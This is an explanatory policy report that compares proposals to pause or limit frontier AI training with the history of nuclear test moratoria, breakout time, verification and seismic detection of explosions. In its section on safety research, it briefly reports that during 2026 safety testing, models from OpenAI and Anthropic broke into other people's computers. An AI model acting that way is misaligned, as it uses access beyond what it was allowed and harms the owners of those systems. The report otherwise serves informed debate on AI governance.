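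Even a binding agreement would require trust. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a training limit signed by China and the NATO countries, none of which can switch off another's chips. He expects them to comply mainly to protect their reputations, which is also the main reason states keep to a moratorium. He would let a state withdraw with four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. Signatories would then have time to respond if an outsider began to build one.

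Scher and colleagues at MIRI describe a staged approach that begins with transparency and confidence-building and adds restrictions as support grows. They would welcome an early declaration as a first stage but would not trust it to prevent a dangerous training run.

#### Breakout time

A limit could also include a safety margin, so that governments have time to respond to cheating. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited centrifuges and uranium stocks so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the deal. This period, called "breakout time", was long enough for other governments to notice and respond. The United States left the deal in 2018.

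A proposal from September 2026 applies the idea to AI. It bases the limit on how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the permitted models to dangerous ones, defined as models that can improve themselves without human help or enable an attack with biological weapons. The target is two to three years. Such estimates are unreliable, so the margin should leave at least one actual year even if the estimate is badly wrong.

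The allowed level of capability therefore has to sit well below the danger point. Each new model helps researchers build its successor, so the last fifth of the way to that point may go faster than the fifth before it. Regulators could also trade one restriction against another. A stronger permitted model with a small cap on chips might leave the same breakout time as a weaker model with twice the cap. If somebody leaked a better training method, regulators would lower the limits again.

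The proposal assumes that self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace, so it would have developers destroy their strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra. But freely downloadable models would survive, and they trail the frontier by only six to eight months. Adding that lag to the one to two years gives a breakout time of about 18 to 32 months, so deletion alone might miss the target, and limits on chips would have to make up the difference. Other governments would also have to believe that the developers had deleted their models, which Barnett thinks nobody could verify. Inspectors could estimate Iran's breakout time by counting centrifuges and weighing uranium, but an estimate for AI would rest on a forecast that experts dispute.

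Replacing the hardware would lengthen breakout time more reliably. In October 2026, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, and more than twenty other researchers proposed a "hardwired pause." Fithian and Holliday explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that factories would stop making chips that can train new models and switch to chips that can only run existing ones, for perhaps ten years. Owners would gradually retire their older chips. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group estimate that going well beyond current models would take hundreds of thousands of training chips for months or years.

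Scher and colleagues also considered scrapping AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a rule-breaker might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and accepted a shorter warning time in return.

### Keep talking and leave training alone

An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026), an American outlet on defence and foreign policy, starts from the premise that Washington and Beijing currently both want to win the competition in AI, but neither wants a software error to start a war. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to take the lead in science and technology.

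Limits on AI look out of reach under current conditions. New START, the last treaty that limited the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, and the great powers have shown little interest in replacing it. War on the Rocks adds several obstacles specific to AI. The same systems serve civilian and military purposes, cheating is hard to detect, and governments are reluctant to reveal what their systems can do. Because nobody knows how large the military advantage will be, no government wants to give it up in advance.

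Confidence-building measures, a much less demanding option, are voluntary arrangements that help rivals understand each other's actions, such as hotlines or advance notice of exercises. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and American officials used it to prevent misunderstandings during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. The two governments agreed on rules for encounters between their navies in 1972 and on centres for exchanging information about nuclear risks in 1987. Both countries kept building more advanced weapons while they made these arrangements.

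AI has already caused the kind of incident that such a channel would handle. War on the Rocks cites a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly started a war between the United States and China in spring 2026, during the American military operation against Iran. An incident channel would let officials check such a report with each other before acting on it. War on the Rocks also cites research in which language models leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises.

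The two governments' stated positions fit this approach better than any other. Before the September summit, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. In its account of the summit, China spoke of preventing misuse together and keeping AI under human control. The two governments' new dialogue and incident channel include no means of verification. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that Trump refuses to slow down because he fears losing ground to China.

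War on the Rocks warns that talks of this sort may become an end in themselves, and that states can easily abandon what they agree to. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European arrangement. War on the Rocks sees some value even in such a departure, because a state that suddenly stops doing what others expect gives them an early warning.

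Communication can leave room for limits later. In August 2026, IFP, a Washington innovation policy think tank, recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare verification measures. It also recommended that national AI institutes cooperate on the technical means of verification. The institutes could share ways of testing models without agreeing on limits on training.

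The Cold War offers some support for that hope. Washington and Moscow signed the hotline agreement less than seven weeks before the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. But the missile crisis had pushed them towards both, so the short interval does not show that one led to the other. A hotline would also do little to reassure anyone who believes that a single training run could be catastrophic, because it would help governments manage an accident only after it had happened.

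### Leave training unrestricted

Opponents of a pause often begin by arguing that it would not stop everyone. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote in 2025 that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", a line quoted in *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay that disputes it. Critics of the 2023 open letter had argued more broadly that if careful countries paused, less careful ones would try to attract their researchers and investors, and some laboratories would train models in secret on computers abroad. In these critics' view, the most powerful models would then come from the people who cared least about safety.

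*The Perils of Pausing AI*, published in August 2026 by the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, uses the nuclear record to argue against treaties. Five states officially had nuclear weapons when the NPT took effect, and four more have acquired them since. The article argues that American promises of protection did more than the treaty to persuade allies to forgo nuclear weapons. It says the United States cannot offer similar protection against hacking, because cyberattacks are already constant and no leader would expect someone else to punish them. Chinese hackers have reportedly used a freely available AI model to attack Taiwanese government websites, so the article contends that a country that stopped improving its own tools would be disarming while under attack.

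The four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT are weak evidence against treaties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so the treaty never bound them, and historians generally date Israel's first weapons to before it took effect in 1970. North Korea joined and later left. The point about protection is stronger, because states received protection in return for restraint and no AI proposal clearly supplies it. But the NPT was meant to keep weapons from spreading to new countries, while the CTBT is meant to stop states that already have them from testing. The CTBT's record is much better.

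Some opponents also distrust the motives behind calls for a pause. Channels TV reports that people in the industry and the White House have accused Anthropic of exaggerating the risks to slow its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI have commercial reasons to welcome rules that competitors would find hard to meet. Those incentives are a reason to let somebody else write the rules and check compliance, but they are little evidence of whether the risks are real.

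#### Would a pause harm safety research?

Critics of the open letter also argued that a pause would harm the safety research it was supposed to protect. Engineers make systems safe by testing them and fixing what goes wrong, and a pause in 2023 would have confined safety researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models. The critics said that researchers before 2020, who had no general-purpose models to experiment on, wrote theories that proved of little use. The critics credited experiments on large models with producing the methods that now make chatbots follow instructions.

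The strength of this objection depends on which models a limit would leave available to researchers. MIRI's draft would allow people to keep running existing models, so researchers working under a limit adopted today could study systems far more capable than GPT-4. The objection applies more strongly to the breakout-time proposal, which would destroy the models that safety researchers most want to examine.

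The AI Futures Project would go further and reserve computing power for safety work, starting at about 5% of each company's total and rising to perhaps 25%. Because safety research is often hard to distinguish from research that makes models more capable, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from this share. A company that used this computing power to improve its products would pay the full cost and give the benefits to its competitors. However, companies may keep their best methods out of experiments they have to publish, which would make those experiments less relevant to their most advanced models.

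Even with generous exceptions, researchers could not study problems that arise only in models above the limit. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to arise there and fear that humanity could not recover from a failure, so they oppose training such models until the theory is much better. Their critics would approach these problems by training a series of models, each slightly stronger than the last. They worry that a pause would end in a sudden leap in capability, because chips and methods would keep improving during it.

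Some developers hope that AI will do the safety research itself, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt this because early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and more capable ones may not be trustworthy. Each side can cite the accidents of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic learned about serious weaknesses by testing their newest models, but during those tests the models broke into other people's computers.

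#### Would a pause concentrate power?

Someone would have to enforce a worldwide limit. Critics fear that an authority strong enough to inspect every large data centre, and to last for decades, could become a permanent tyranny. Some consider that outcome comparable to extinction, so they would oppose a pause even if it worked. They can point to MIRI's draft, which would centralise computing, track researchers and start with an executive council of only two members, the United States and China.

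Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might gain unrivalled economic and military power. They would limit the new authority by defining its powers narrowly, placing it under several governments and making its work transparent. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near and a single company is likely to control it. Someone who expects many companies to have similar systems, or expects superintelligence much later, would see the proposal as accepting certain harm now to prevent harm that may never occur.

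Some limits are also easier to abuse than others. The AI Futures Project notes that a rule on how companies divide their computing power applies to all of them equally. A rule based on expert judgments of risk could be more precise, but a government could use it to punish a company it disliked.

### Where the views part on the facts

People will go on disagreeing about how much risk to accept and whom to trust with power. Part of the dispute, though, turns on five questions of fact:

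1. Why did states stop testing nuclear weapons, and do AI developers have similar reasons to stop large training runs? Those who would stop first are counting on such reasons, since nothing else would hold a voluntary limit in place.
2. Can outsiders detect a large training run as reliably as the monitoring stations detect a nuclear explosion? MIRI's researchers think states will need access to each other's data centres, while supporters of a quick interim deal would begin with satellites and spies.
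3. Can governments build a verification system before any agreement binds them? If they can, the choice between stopping first and verifying first becomes less stark.
4. Does the prospect of a ban set off a rush to train and to buy chips, and does capability jump when the ban ends? Opponents of a pause expect at least the jump.
5. Which states and companies have to join, and at what point should an agreement take effect? Estimates of how long the United States could safely wait for China, and both for everyone else, range from months to years.

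## Why nuclear testing stopped and whether AI developers have similar reasons

The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had all carried out their last nuclear tests by September 1992, more than a year before negotiations on the CTBT began. The treaty therefore cannot have started these moratoria, though its signatures and monitoring network may have helped to keep them going.

Governments had stopped testing twice before, in 1958 and 1985, and resumed both times. Comparing those halts with the one that lasted suggests which conditions mattered.

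### The halt of 1958 to 1961

In 1958 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons, and fallout from their open-air tests worried people around the world. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March, having just finished a series of tests. The other two kept testing, so the Soviet Union resumed in the autumn. By early November all three had stopped, as talks on a test ban opened in Geneva. They carried out 116 tests that year and none in 1959.

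No signed agreement bound any country to the halt, and the talks stalled over inspections. At the end of 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to announce any resumption in advance. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had never joined the halt, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

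The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb on 1 September. It blamed the French tests and Western threats over Berlin, where East Germany had begun building the Wall two weeks earlier. A long test series takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have started work while the halt was still in place. By early November the Soviet Union had exploded more than 50 devices, including the largest bomb in history. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. The world total reached 178 tests in 1962, the most in any year.

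Both sides still had much to learn from tests. Thermonuclear weapons, which use a fission explosion to set off a much larger fusion one, were only a few years old, and designers wanted lighter versions for the new long-range missiles. During the halt, American scientists found a partial substitute in a few dozen experiments with nuclear yields equivalent to less than a pound of TNT. They used these to check that an accident would not set off a warhead, but could learn little about new designs from them. In March 1962 President John F. Kennedy said that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

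### The halt of 1985 to 1987

Gorbachev's first moratorium began on 6 August 1985, forty years after Hiroshima. He invited the United States to join and extended the halt several times, but the Americans carried out 14 tests in 1986.

President Ronald Reagan's administration argued that a country relying on nuclear weapons had to test them, to be sure of its existing warheads and to develop new ones. Its missile defence programme included an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which nobody could develop without nuclear tests. Officials also doubted they could verify a Soviet halt and suspected that Moscow had finished the tests it needed beforehand.

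Gorbachev's offer won some support in Washington. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for most tests for a year if the Soviet Union also refrained from them. Congress dropped the measure that October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, about three weeks after the first American test of that year.

A government that stops testing alone gives up data that its rival keeps collecting. Gorbachev accepted that disadvantage for about eighteen months, but his example did not change what American weapons designers wanted from tests.

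### What changed after 1990

The next Soviet halt began under domestic pressure. The Soviet Union had carried out 468 of its 715 tests in Kazakhstan, where a popular movement against testing formed around the Semipalatinsk test site. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025) credits those protests with closing the site and helping to bring about the one-year moratorium of October 1991. The Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of that year, which removed much of the American case for new warheads.

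American campaigners then pressed members of Congress from both parties for a matching halt, which large majorities in both chambers approved as part of a spending bill. President George H. W. Bush objected strongly but signed the bill in early October 1992. He vowed to undo the measure the following year, but he lost the election that November. Workers in Nevada had nearly finished preparing Icecap, a joint test with Britain, and its tower was still standing decades later.

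The 1992 law did not simply ban testing. It set out a sequence:

- The United States would carry out no tests for nine months, until July 1993.
- It could then carry out up to 15 tests by the end of September 1996, mainly to make warheads safer.
- After that it could not test at all, unless another country did.

President Bill Clinton never used the 15 tests. In July 1993, on the advice of his energy secretary, he extended the moratorium and decided to seek a worldwide ban. India's tests in May 1998 met the condition in the law's last step, so the American moratorium has since been presidential policy.

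| | 1958–1961 | 1985–1987 | Since 1990–1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the main rival stop too? | Yes | No | Yes, within two years |
| Did designers still need tests? | Yes, for new thermonuclear warheads | Yes, in the US view | Much less, in both countries |
| Relations between Washington and Moscow | Crisis over Berlin | Improving, but still rivals | Cold War over |
| Outcome | Soviet resumption, then a record number of tests | Soviet resumption | No known US or Russian test explosion since |

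Several conditions changed together around 1990, so the three cases cannot be used to isolate a single cause. However, treaty talks were not enough to sustain a halt in 1961, when both sides wanted new weapons and a crisis broke out.

### Why the moratorium has lasted

By 1992 the United States and the Soviet Union had carried out 1,745 tests between them. They had reliable designs for every kind of warhead they deployed and would have learned little from one more test. A ban let them keep those weapons but meant giving up some future designs. According to a 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, even experienced nuclear powers are unlikely to be able to deploy strategic weapons outside the range of their past tests without several new explosions of more than a kiloton.

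This explanation is weaker for countries that stopped testing while they still had much to learn. China had carried out only 45 tests when it stopped. In *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, a brief for the Deep Cuts Commission (an arms control research project), Rusten (2026) argues that China would gain far more from renewed testing than the United States or Russia would. India has an even clearer motive to resume. One of the scientists who prepared its 1998 tests said in 2009 that its thermonuclear device had fallen well short of its intended yield, yet India has not tested again.

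#### Stockpile stewardship

Warheads age, so American laboratories built a programme called stockpile stewardship to show, without nuclear tests, that they would still work. Technicians take some warheads apart each year and look for signs of decay. At Los Alamos, a machine X-rays a mock warhead core, made with another heavy metal in place of plutonium, as explosives crush it. Scientists in tunnels under the Nevada desert use real plutonium in subcritical experiments. Lasers in California briefly reproduce some of the conditions inside a thermonuclear explosion.

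Physicists feed the results into computer models of the whole explosion and check those models against the records of past tests. Brandon Williams, who runs the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of American warheads, told senators in 2025 that this data was the scientific basis for trusting the stockpile and that he would not advise testing. The substitute for testing therefore depends on past tests, and a country that had conducted only two or three could not build an equally good one.

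The US energy and defence secretaries have certified every year since 1996 that they see no technical or military need to test. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), Jill Hruby, a former head of the NNSA, has said that very small nuclear explosions would provide additional information but that the laboratories do not need them to maintain the stockpile.

Stewardship cannot explain why the United States stopped testing in 1992, because most of the programme did not exist yet. In 1999, the Senate rejected the treaty partly because of doubts about the programme. Stewardship better explains why no president since has had to choose between testing and an arsenal he could not trust. It also gave the weapons laboratories work and money. The NNSA's budget is now about $25 billion a year, although that also covers building warheads and naval reactors.

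When President Jacques Chirac resumed French nuclear testing in 1995, he planned a final series of up to eight explosions, partly to collect data for a simulation programme. He declared the work complete after the sixth, in January 1996, and France signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September.

#### Diplomatic cost and fear of imitation

Chirac's tests set off boycotts of French goods and protests across the Pacific. They show that a government will accept such a backlash for something it badly wants, but also that the backlash is strong enough to keep a test series short. The backlash was stronger because the tests came soon after May 1995, when the members of the NPT agreed to extend it indefinitely. The promise of a test ban by the end of 1996 had helped persuade the countries without nuclear weapons to agree.

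India faced sanctions after its 1998 tests. Ten years later it reaffirmed its moratorium to win access to foreign nuclear fuel and reactors, which it would probably lose if it tested again. North Korea, which had little trade or goodwill to lose, tested six times despite sanctions.

The nuclear powers also expect others to follow if one of them tests. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, warned in April 2026 of a "spiral" that might never stop, AP reported. Rusten thinks the United States and Russia would lose most from such a spiral, because countries with less experience would catch up. She considers China extremely unlikely to test first while the other two hold back. American specialists made the same argument in *Experts*, a Defense News article (Losey, 2025).

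Preparing a test is also slow. The Arms Control Association estimates that the United States would need at least 18 months for a simple underground demonstration. An instrumented test of several kilotons might take three years or more and cost several hundred million dollars. Other governments would have time to object or prepare their own tests, so the first country to resume testing could not expect to stay ahead for long.

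#### How much the treaty contributed

The treaty probably mattered most to countries that joined the halt late. China tested until less than two months before the treaty opened for signature and then stopped, although its designers could have learned more from further tests. The approaching treaty explains that timing better than any technical reason. India and Pakistan never signed, but the treaty helped make any test by them a violation of what nearly every other government expected.

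The United States and Russia already had reasons to stop testing, because the Cold War had ended and both had large stores of test data. The combination of treaty signatures, moratoria and monitoring then made it easier for each to believe that the other had stopped, which did more to maintain restraint than to create it.

### The strain since 2023

Russia's withdrawal of its ratification of the test ban treaty in November 2023 removed one of the signs that it would not test. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, some Russian commentators had called for a nuclear explosion to show that the arsenal worked and to frighten Western countries out of arming Ukraine. The government did not follow their advice and said it would keep to its moratorium as long as the United States did. Rusten notes that satellite images published in 2023 showed new tunnels, roads or buildings at the Russian,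 Chinese and American test sites.

The American challenge was more direct. On 29 October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi Jinping, President Donald Trump wrote on social media that he had ordered the Department of War, his administration's name for the Pentagon, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. He did not say what kind of test he meant. Russia had just announced trials of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, neither of which involved a nuclear explosion. The Pentagon tests missiles, while the Energy Department is responsible for warheads. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, an episode of their arms control podcast, Lewis and Stein (2025) therefore first took the post to mean missile tests, though the United States already conducts those regularly.

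Two days after Trump's post, the United States for the first time voted against an annual UN resolution supporting the test ban, and was the only country to do so. On 2 November, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions. But in an interview broadcast the same day, Trump said that the United States would test as other countries did, and accused Russia and China of testing in secret.

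Putin's reply was conditional, as his earlier policy had been. He asked officials for proposals on possible preparations for a test, and his spokesman said this was not an order to begin preparing. China denied testing and urged the United States to keep its moratorium.

The American position had hardened by February 2026. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the United States was ready to match the alleged secret explosions with its own low-yield tests, according to AFP's *US will match Chinese low-yield N-tests* (2026). In March his superior, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that not testing put the country at an "intolerable disadvantage". But he also said nobody had decided what a testing programme would look like, Reuters' *State Dept* (2026) reported.

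Schneider, a former Pentagon official, defends the order in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2026). Schneider points out that six consecutive State Department reports, four of them from the Biden administration, described covert Russian and Chinese tests. If those reports are right, the United States has kept to a stricter rule than its rivals. But nobody has independently confirmed the tests, and the Arms Control Association argues that explosions as small as those alleged would give an experienced nuclear power little of military value.

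The people in charge of the American arsenal have not asked for tests. Admiral Richard Correll, the nominee to command the country's nuclear forces, supported the latest finding that the arsenal is reliable without them, according to Military Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026). In May Wright told a Senate committee that there was still no technical need, but that the president might have "other reasons" for a test. TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing* reported his remarks and Williams's continued opposition to a return to testing. Stewardship can answer a technical argument for testing, but not a president's wish to send a message with a test.

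No confirmed nuclear explosion has followed Trump's order. The United States set off a large blast under the Nevada desert on 30 September 2026, but NNSA (2026) described it as a chemical explosion to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* noted afterwards that the US government had still not said whether it would resume explosive nuclear tests.

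Whether nuclear testing would resume was still an open question in late November. Comănescu (2026) reported in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* that Mikhail Ulyanov, a senior Russian diplomat, called it "too optimistic" to rule out new tests. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin jointly declared in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

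Thirteen months without an explosion are weaker evidence of restraint than they seem. The Arms Control Association's estimate implies that even if Trump had firmly ordered an underground demonstration test in October 2025, it could not have happened before about April 2027.

### What a training run gives its developer

When the United States stopped testing, it kept its arsenal, and every warhead in service worked as well as before. A halt to large training runs would also leave existing models in use, but developers would give up their next product.

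A nuclear test is more like evaluating a finished AI model than training one, because it shows whether a design works. Training produces the model itself, including the abilities that customers pay for and that armed forces may want. The closest nuclear equivalent to training would be a stage when countries could build better bombs only by testing them. Thermonuclear weapons were near that stage in 1958, and the testing halt that began that year collapsed.

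Frontier developers still learn a great deal from each new model. OpenAI's Astra could attack well-protected systems in ways that GPT-4, the company's best model three years earlier, could not. No company is near the position of the weapons laboratories in 1992, when they had run over a thousand tests and had little left to learn about their existing warheads.

The weapons laboratories earned nothing from a test and lost no customers when testing ended, whereas AI companies have investors who expect growth and rivals who could take their customers. Governments that want to win the competition in AI also have reasons to keep training going.

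AI developers share one of the nuclear powers' reasons for stopping. A freeze favours whoever is ahead, so the leading American companies might gain from a halt that also held back everyone behind them. But a limit in FLOP set above the present frontier would let the followers catch up by training up to it. The test ban froze each country's experience where it stood, so China could not lawfully carry out the 985 more tests it would need to draw level with the United States. For a training limit to protect a lead in the same way, it would have to be set below what the followers have already reached, which would stop the leaders' work completely.

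Fear of imitation also works differently for AI developers. Russia's promise not to test first helps maintain the moratorium because nobody else is testing. Demis Hassabis set a similar condition for supporting a pause, but it has the opposite effect because all his rivals are still training. Conditional promises can sustain a halt, but starting one requires somebody to get the parties to stop at the same time.

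A developer could also break a training halt much faster than a country could resume nuclear testing. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips would complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days, while the United States would need at least 18 months to carry out a nuclear test. OpenAI restarted its training in October after 11 days. A rival that learned of a broken promise only when the new model appeared would have had no time to respond.

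### Possible substitutes for larger runs

Stockpile stewardship worked because it gave governments most of what they wanted from tests. A substitute for larger training runs would have to give developers most of what they want from new models, which is income and an advantage over competitors.

Under the temporary ban that the AI Futures Project proposes, companies would keep earning money by selling access to existing models, which is the nearest equivalent of keeping the warheads. The leading companies' advantage over competitors would not last, however. A warhead deters just as well when a rival has one of equal quality, but a company whose model is no better than the others must compete on price. If the halt did not cover developers of freely downloadable models, the leading companies would soon be charging for something that customers could get for free.

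Smaller training runs could replace part of the research. Developers already use them to predict the results of larger ones. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's final training score, a measure of how well the model predicts text, from runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth as much computation. Weapons laboratories use simulation in a similar way, but a simulation showing that an existing warhead will work removes the reason to test it, whereas a forecast that a larger model would be excellent makes the developer more eager to train it.

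Small training runs also help researchers find more efficient methods, which would force regulators to keep lowering the limit. Each reduction would rule out some of the research that had made the limit acceptable. Subcritical experiments don't create this problem, because even a thousand of them would not produce a new thermonuclear weapon.

Paying AI researchers to work on safety would be the closest equivalent to what the American government offered its weapons scientists. When Clinton committed to a complete test ban in 1995, he promised the laboratories a strong stewardship programme, with modern facilities and money to keep their staff. He also promised to consider leaving the treaty if they could no longer vouch for an essential warhead. AI researchers might accept a similar arrangement, since many already want more time for safety work.

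AI companies would probably need more persuading than their employees. The AI Futures Project's plan to make companies do safety research at their own expense is closer to a tax than to compensation. A government could pay instead, but it would have to make up for the profits that investors expect from future models, whereas the weapons laboratories had no such profits to lose.

Substitutes for training new models suit governments somewhat better than companies. A government that mainly feared falling behind a rival might accept its existing models and a large safety programme if it knew the rival had stopped too. It could then restrain its own companies by law, as Congress did with the weapons laboratories in 1992 over the president's objections.

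### What would show that developers accept a substitute

The pauses of 2026 do not settle the question, because OpenAI and Anthropic stopped only to repair their safeguards. Better evidence would come from choices that cost a company something:

- A developer with the chips and money for a larger run postpones it for longer than its lead over the nearest competitor, and lets an outsider confirm this.
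- Its published accounts show that it moved the idle computing to customers or safety research and could still pay its costs.
- Investors put money into a company that has agreed not to train a larger model for several years.
- Companies support a law with fixed limits and dates, including limits that would delay a model they have already planned.
- Independent experts certify each year that existing models meet a stated public need, such as defence against hacking, and the government accepts their finding as a reason not to train larger ones.

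Any of these could still happen for another reason. A company might postpone a run because it was short of chips or electricity, or support a law because it expected the rules to hurt smaller competitors more. The most convincing evidence would be a developer keeping to its limit after a rival had released a stronger model. The American moratorium survived a comparable challenge in 1998, when India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. The 1992 law no longer prevented an American test, but Clinton did not order one. However, the United States already had a far larger arsenal than either country, while an AI company in that position would be losing customers to the new model.

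## Whether a large training run can be detected as a nuclear explosion can

On 11 May 1998 seismologists around the world recorded India's first nuclear explosions in 24 years. Two days later India announced that it had exploded two more devices, with a combined yield of less than a kiloton, and seismologists outside India found no trace of them.

Monitoring has improved since then, but outsiders can still detect nuclear explosions only above a certain size. They would also miss AI training runs below some size. That threshold would be much less certain, because a training run produces no shock wave and takes place in data centers that are also used for ordinary computing.

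### How the monitoring system detects an explosion

The International Monitoring System (IMS) uses four kinds of sensor, because a test may take place underground, underwater or in the open air.

| Sensors | Planned number | What they measure | What they add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 stations | Vibrations in the ground | Place, time and strength of an underground explosion |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 stations | Sound waves in the oceans | Explosions in or just above the sea |
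| Infrasound | 60 stations | Air-pressure waves too low for people to hear | Explosions in the air or near the ground |
| Radionuclide | 80 stations, 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and gases | Evidence that an explosion was nuclear |

Seismic stations matter most, since every known test after 1980 took place underground. The blast squeezes the surrounding rock and sends out waves that cross the planet in about 20 minutes. The waves reach stations at different distances at different times, and analysts use these times to calculate where and when the explosion happened. Many stations are arrays, groups of seismometers spread over several kilometres. Adding up their readings strengthens a real signal and cancels much of the random noise. Kitov (2026) explains in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that the gain grows with the square root of the number of sensors,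 so 16 sensors can in theory pick up a signal four times weaker than one can.

Thousands of earthquakes a year are as strong as a small nuclear test. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault that may be kilometres long, producing strong, slow waves along the Earth's surface. An explosion pushes outwards from a small cavity and produces much weaker surface waves. Analysts tell the two apart by comparing the surface waves with the faster waves that travel through the Earth. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) warns that this comparison becomes difficult below about magnitude 4 to 4.5, where the surface waves are usually too faint to measure.

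Eleven stations are enough for the oceans because sound can travel thousands of kilometres through a deep layer of seawater. Infrasound stations help detect explosions in the open air, which pass little of their energy into the ground. Their seismic signals may be weak, but their pressure waves travel far. Infrasound also helps analysts recognise quarry blasts, which disturb the air much more than a deeply buried test does.

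Only radioactivity can confirm that an explosion was nuclear. Radionuclide stations draw air through filters, and some also collect xenon, a gas that can leak out of an underground cavity because it hardly reacts with rock. Analysts then use weather records to estimate where the xenon came from. This method is slow and sometimes fails. A station in Canada detected xenon about two weeks after North Korea's 2006 test, no station detected any after the 2009 test, and a Japanese station detected it about 55 days after the February 2013 test.

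Under the treaty, the monitoring organisation reports what its stations recorded, and the member states make the final judgement on whether the event was a test, as Osugi (2026) points out in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*.

### The signal of a one-kiloton explosion

Seismologists describe the strength of a signal by its magnitude. The scale is logarithmic, so one unit more means ten times as much ground motion. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a formula based on tests in hard rock at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk:

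magnitude ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 4.45 in this formula. The IMS should identify it, because the CTBTO (2026) puts the system's current limit at about 500 tonnes of TNT, or about magnitude 4.2.

The same explosion would produce a weaker signal in Nevada, where the rock beneath the site absorbs more of the energy. The Nevada formula is 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield), which gives a magnitude of 3.92 for one kiloton. A lawful Soviet test of 150 kilotons had a magnitude of about 6.1, but an analyst who applied the Nevada formula would have estimated nearly 470 kilotons, three times the limit in the 1974 treaty. The Reagan administration accused Moscow of probable violations in the 1980s, and many seismologists blamed the accusations on this error. In 1988 each government measured a test at the other's site, which helped settle the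 dispute.

A tester can weaken the signal by setting off the device in a large underground chamber, a technique called decoupling. The hot gas expands before it reaches the walls and pushes on them more gently, so less energy enters the rock. In a 1966 American experiment in a Mississippi salt dome, decoupling reduced the ground motion by a factor of about 70.

Dividing the ground motion by 70 lowers the magnitude by log₁₀(70), or about 1.85:

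4.45 − 1.85 = 2.60

An unmuffled explosion would need a yield of only about 3.4 tonnes to produce the same signal. (Dividing the yield by 70 instead of the ground motion would give a magnitude of 3.1, which understates the effect.)

A signal of magnitude 2.6 is far too weak for the IMS to identify as a nuclear test. *Calibration of local magnitude scales for use in seismic monitoring*, a US report from the mid-1990s, concluded that anyone worried about decoupling would have to identify events between magnitudes 2.0 and 3.5, which distant stations were unlikely to record. Monitors would need nearby sensors and a way to rule out ordinary blasts. Khalturin and colleagues estimated that the United States, Russia, China and several other countries together used about five million tonnes of chemical explosive a year. Miners usually fire their charges in sequence, which helps monitors by making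 the signal 1.5 to 2 magnitudes weaker than that of a single efficient blast.

Kitov reports that Soviet engineers hid one nuclear explosion from foreign seismometers by setting it off in a cavity left by an earlier explosion. But muffling a test has drawbacks. Tunnel-shaped chambers are easier to dig than large spheres, but they weaken the signal only 5 to 10 times. Radioactive gas may also seep out through cracks in hard rock and reveal a test that seismometers missed. Thick salt seals best, which limits where a tester could rely on this method.

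### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

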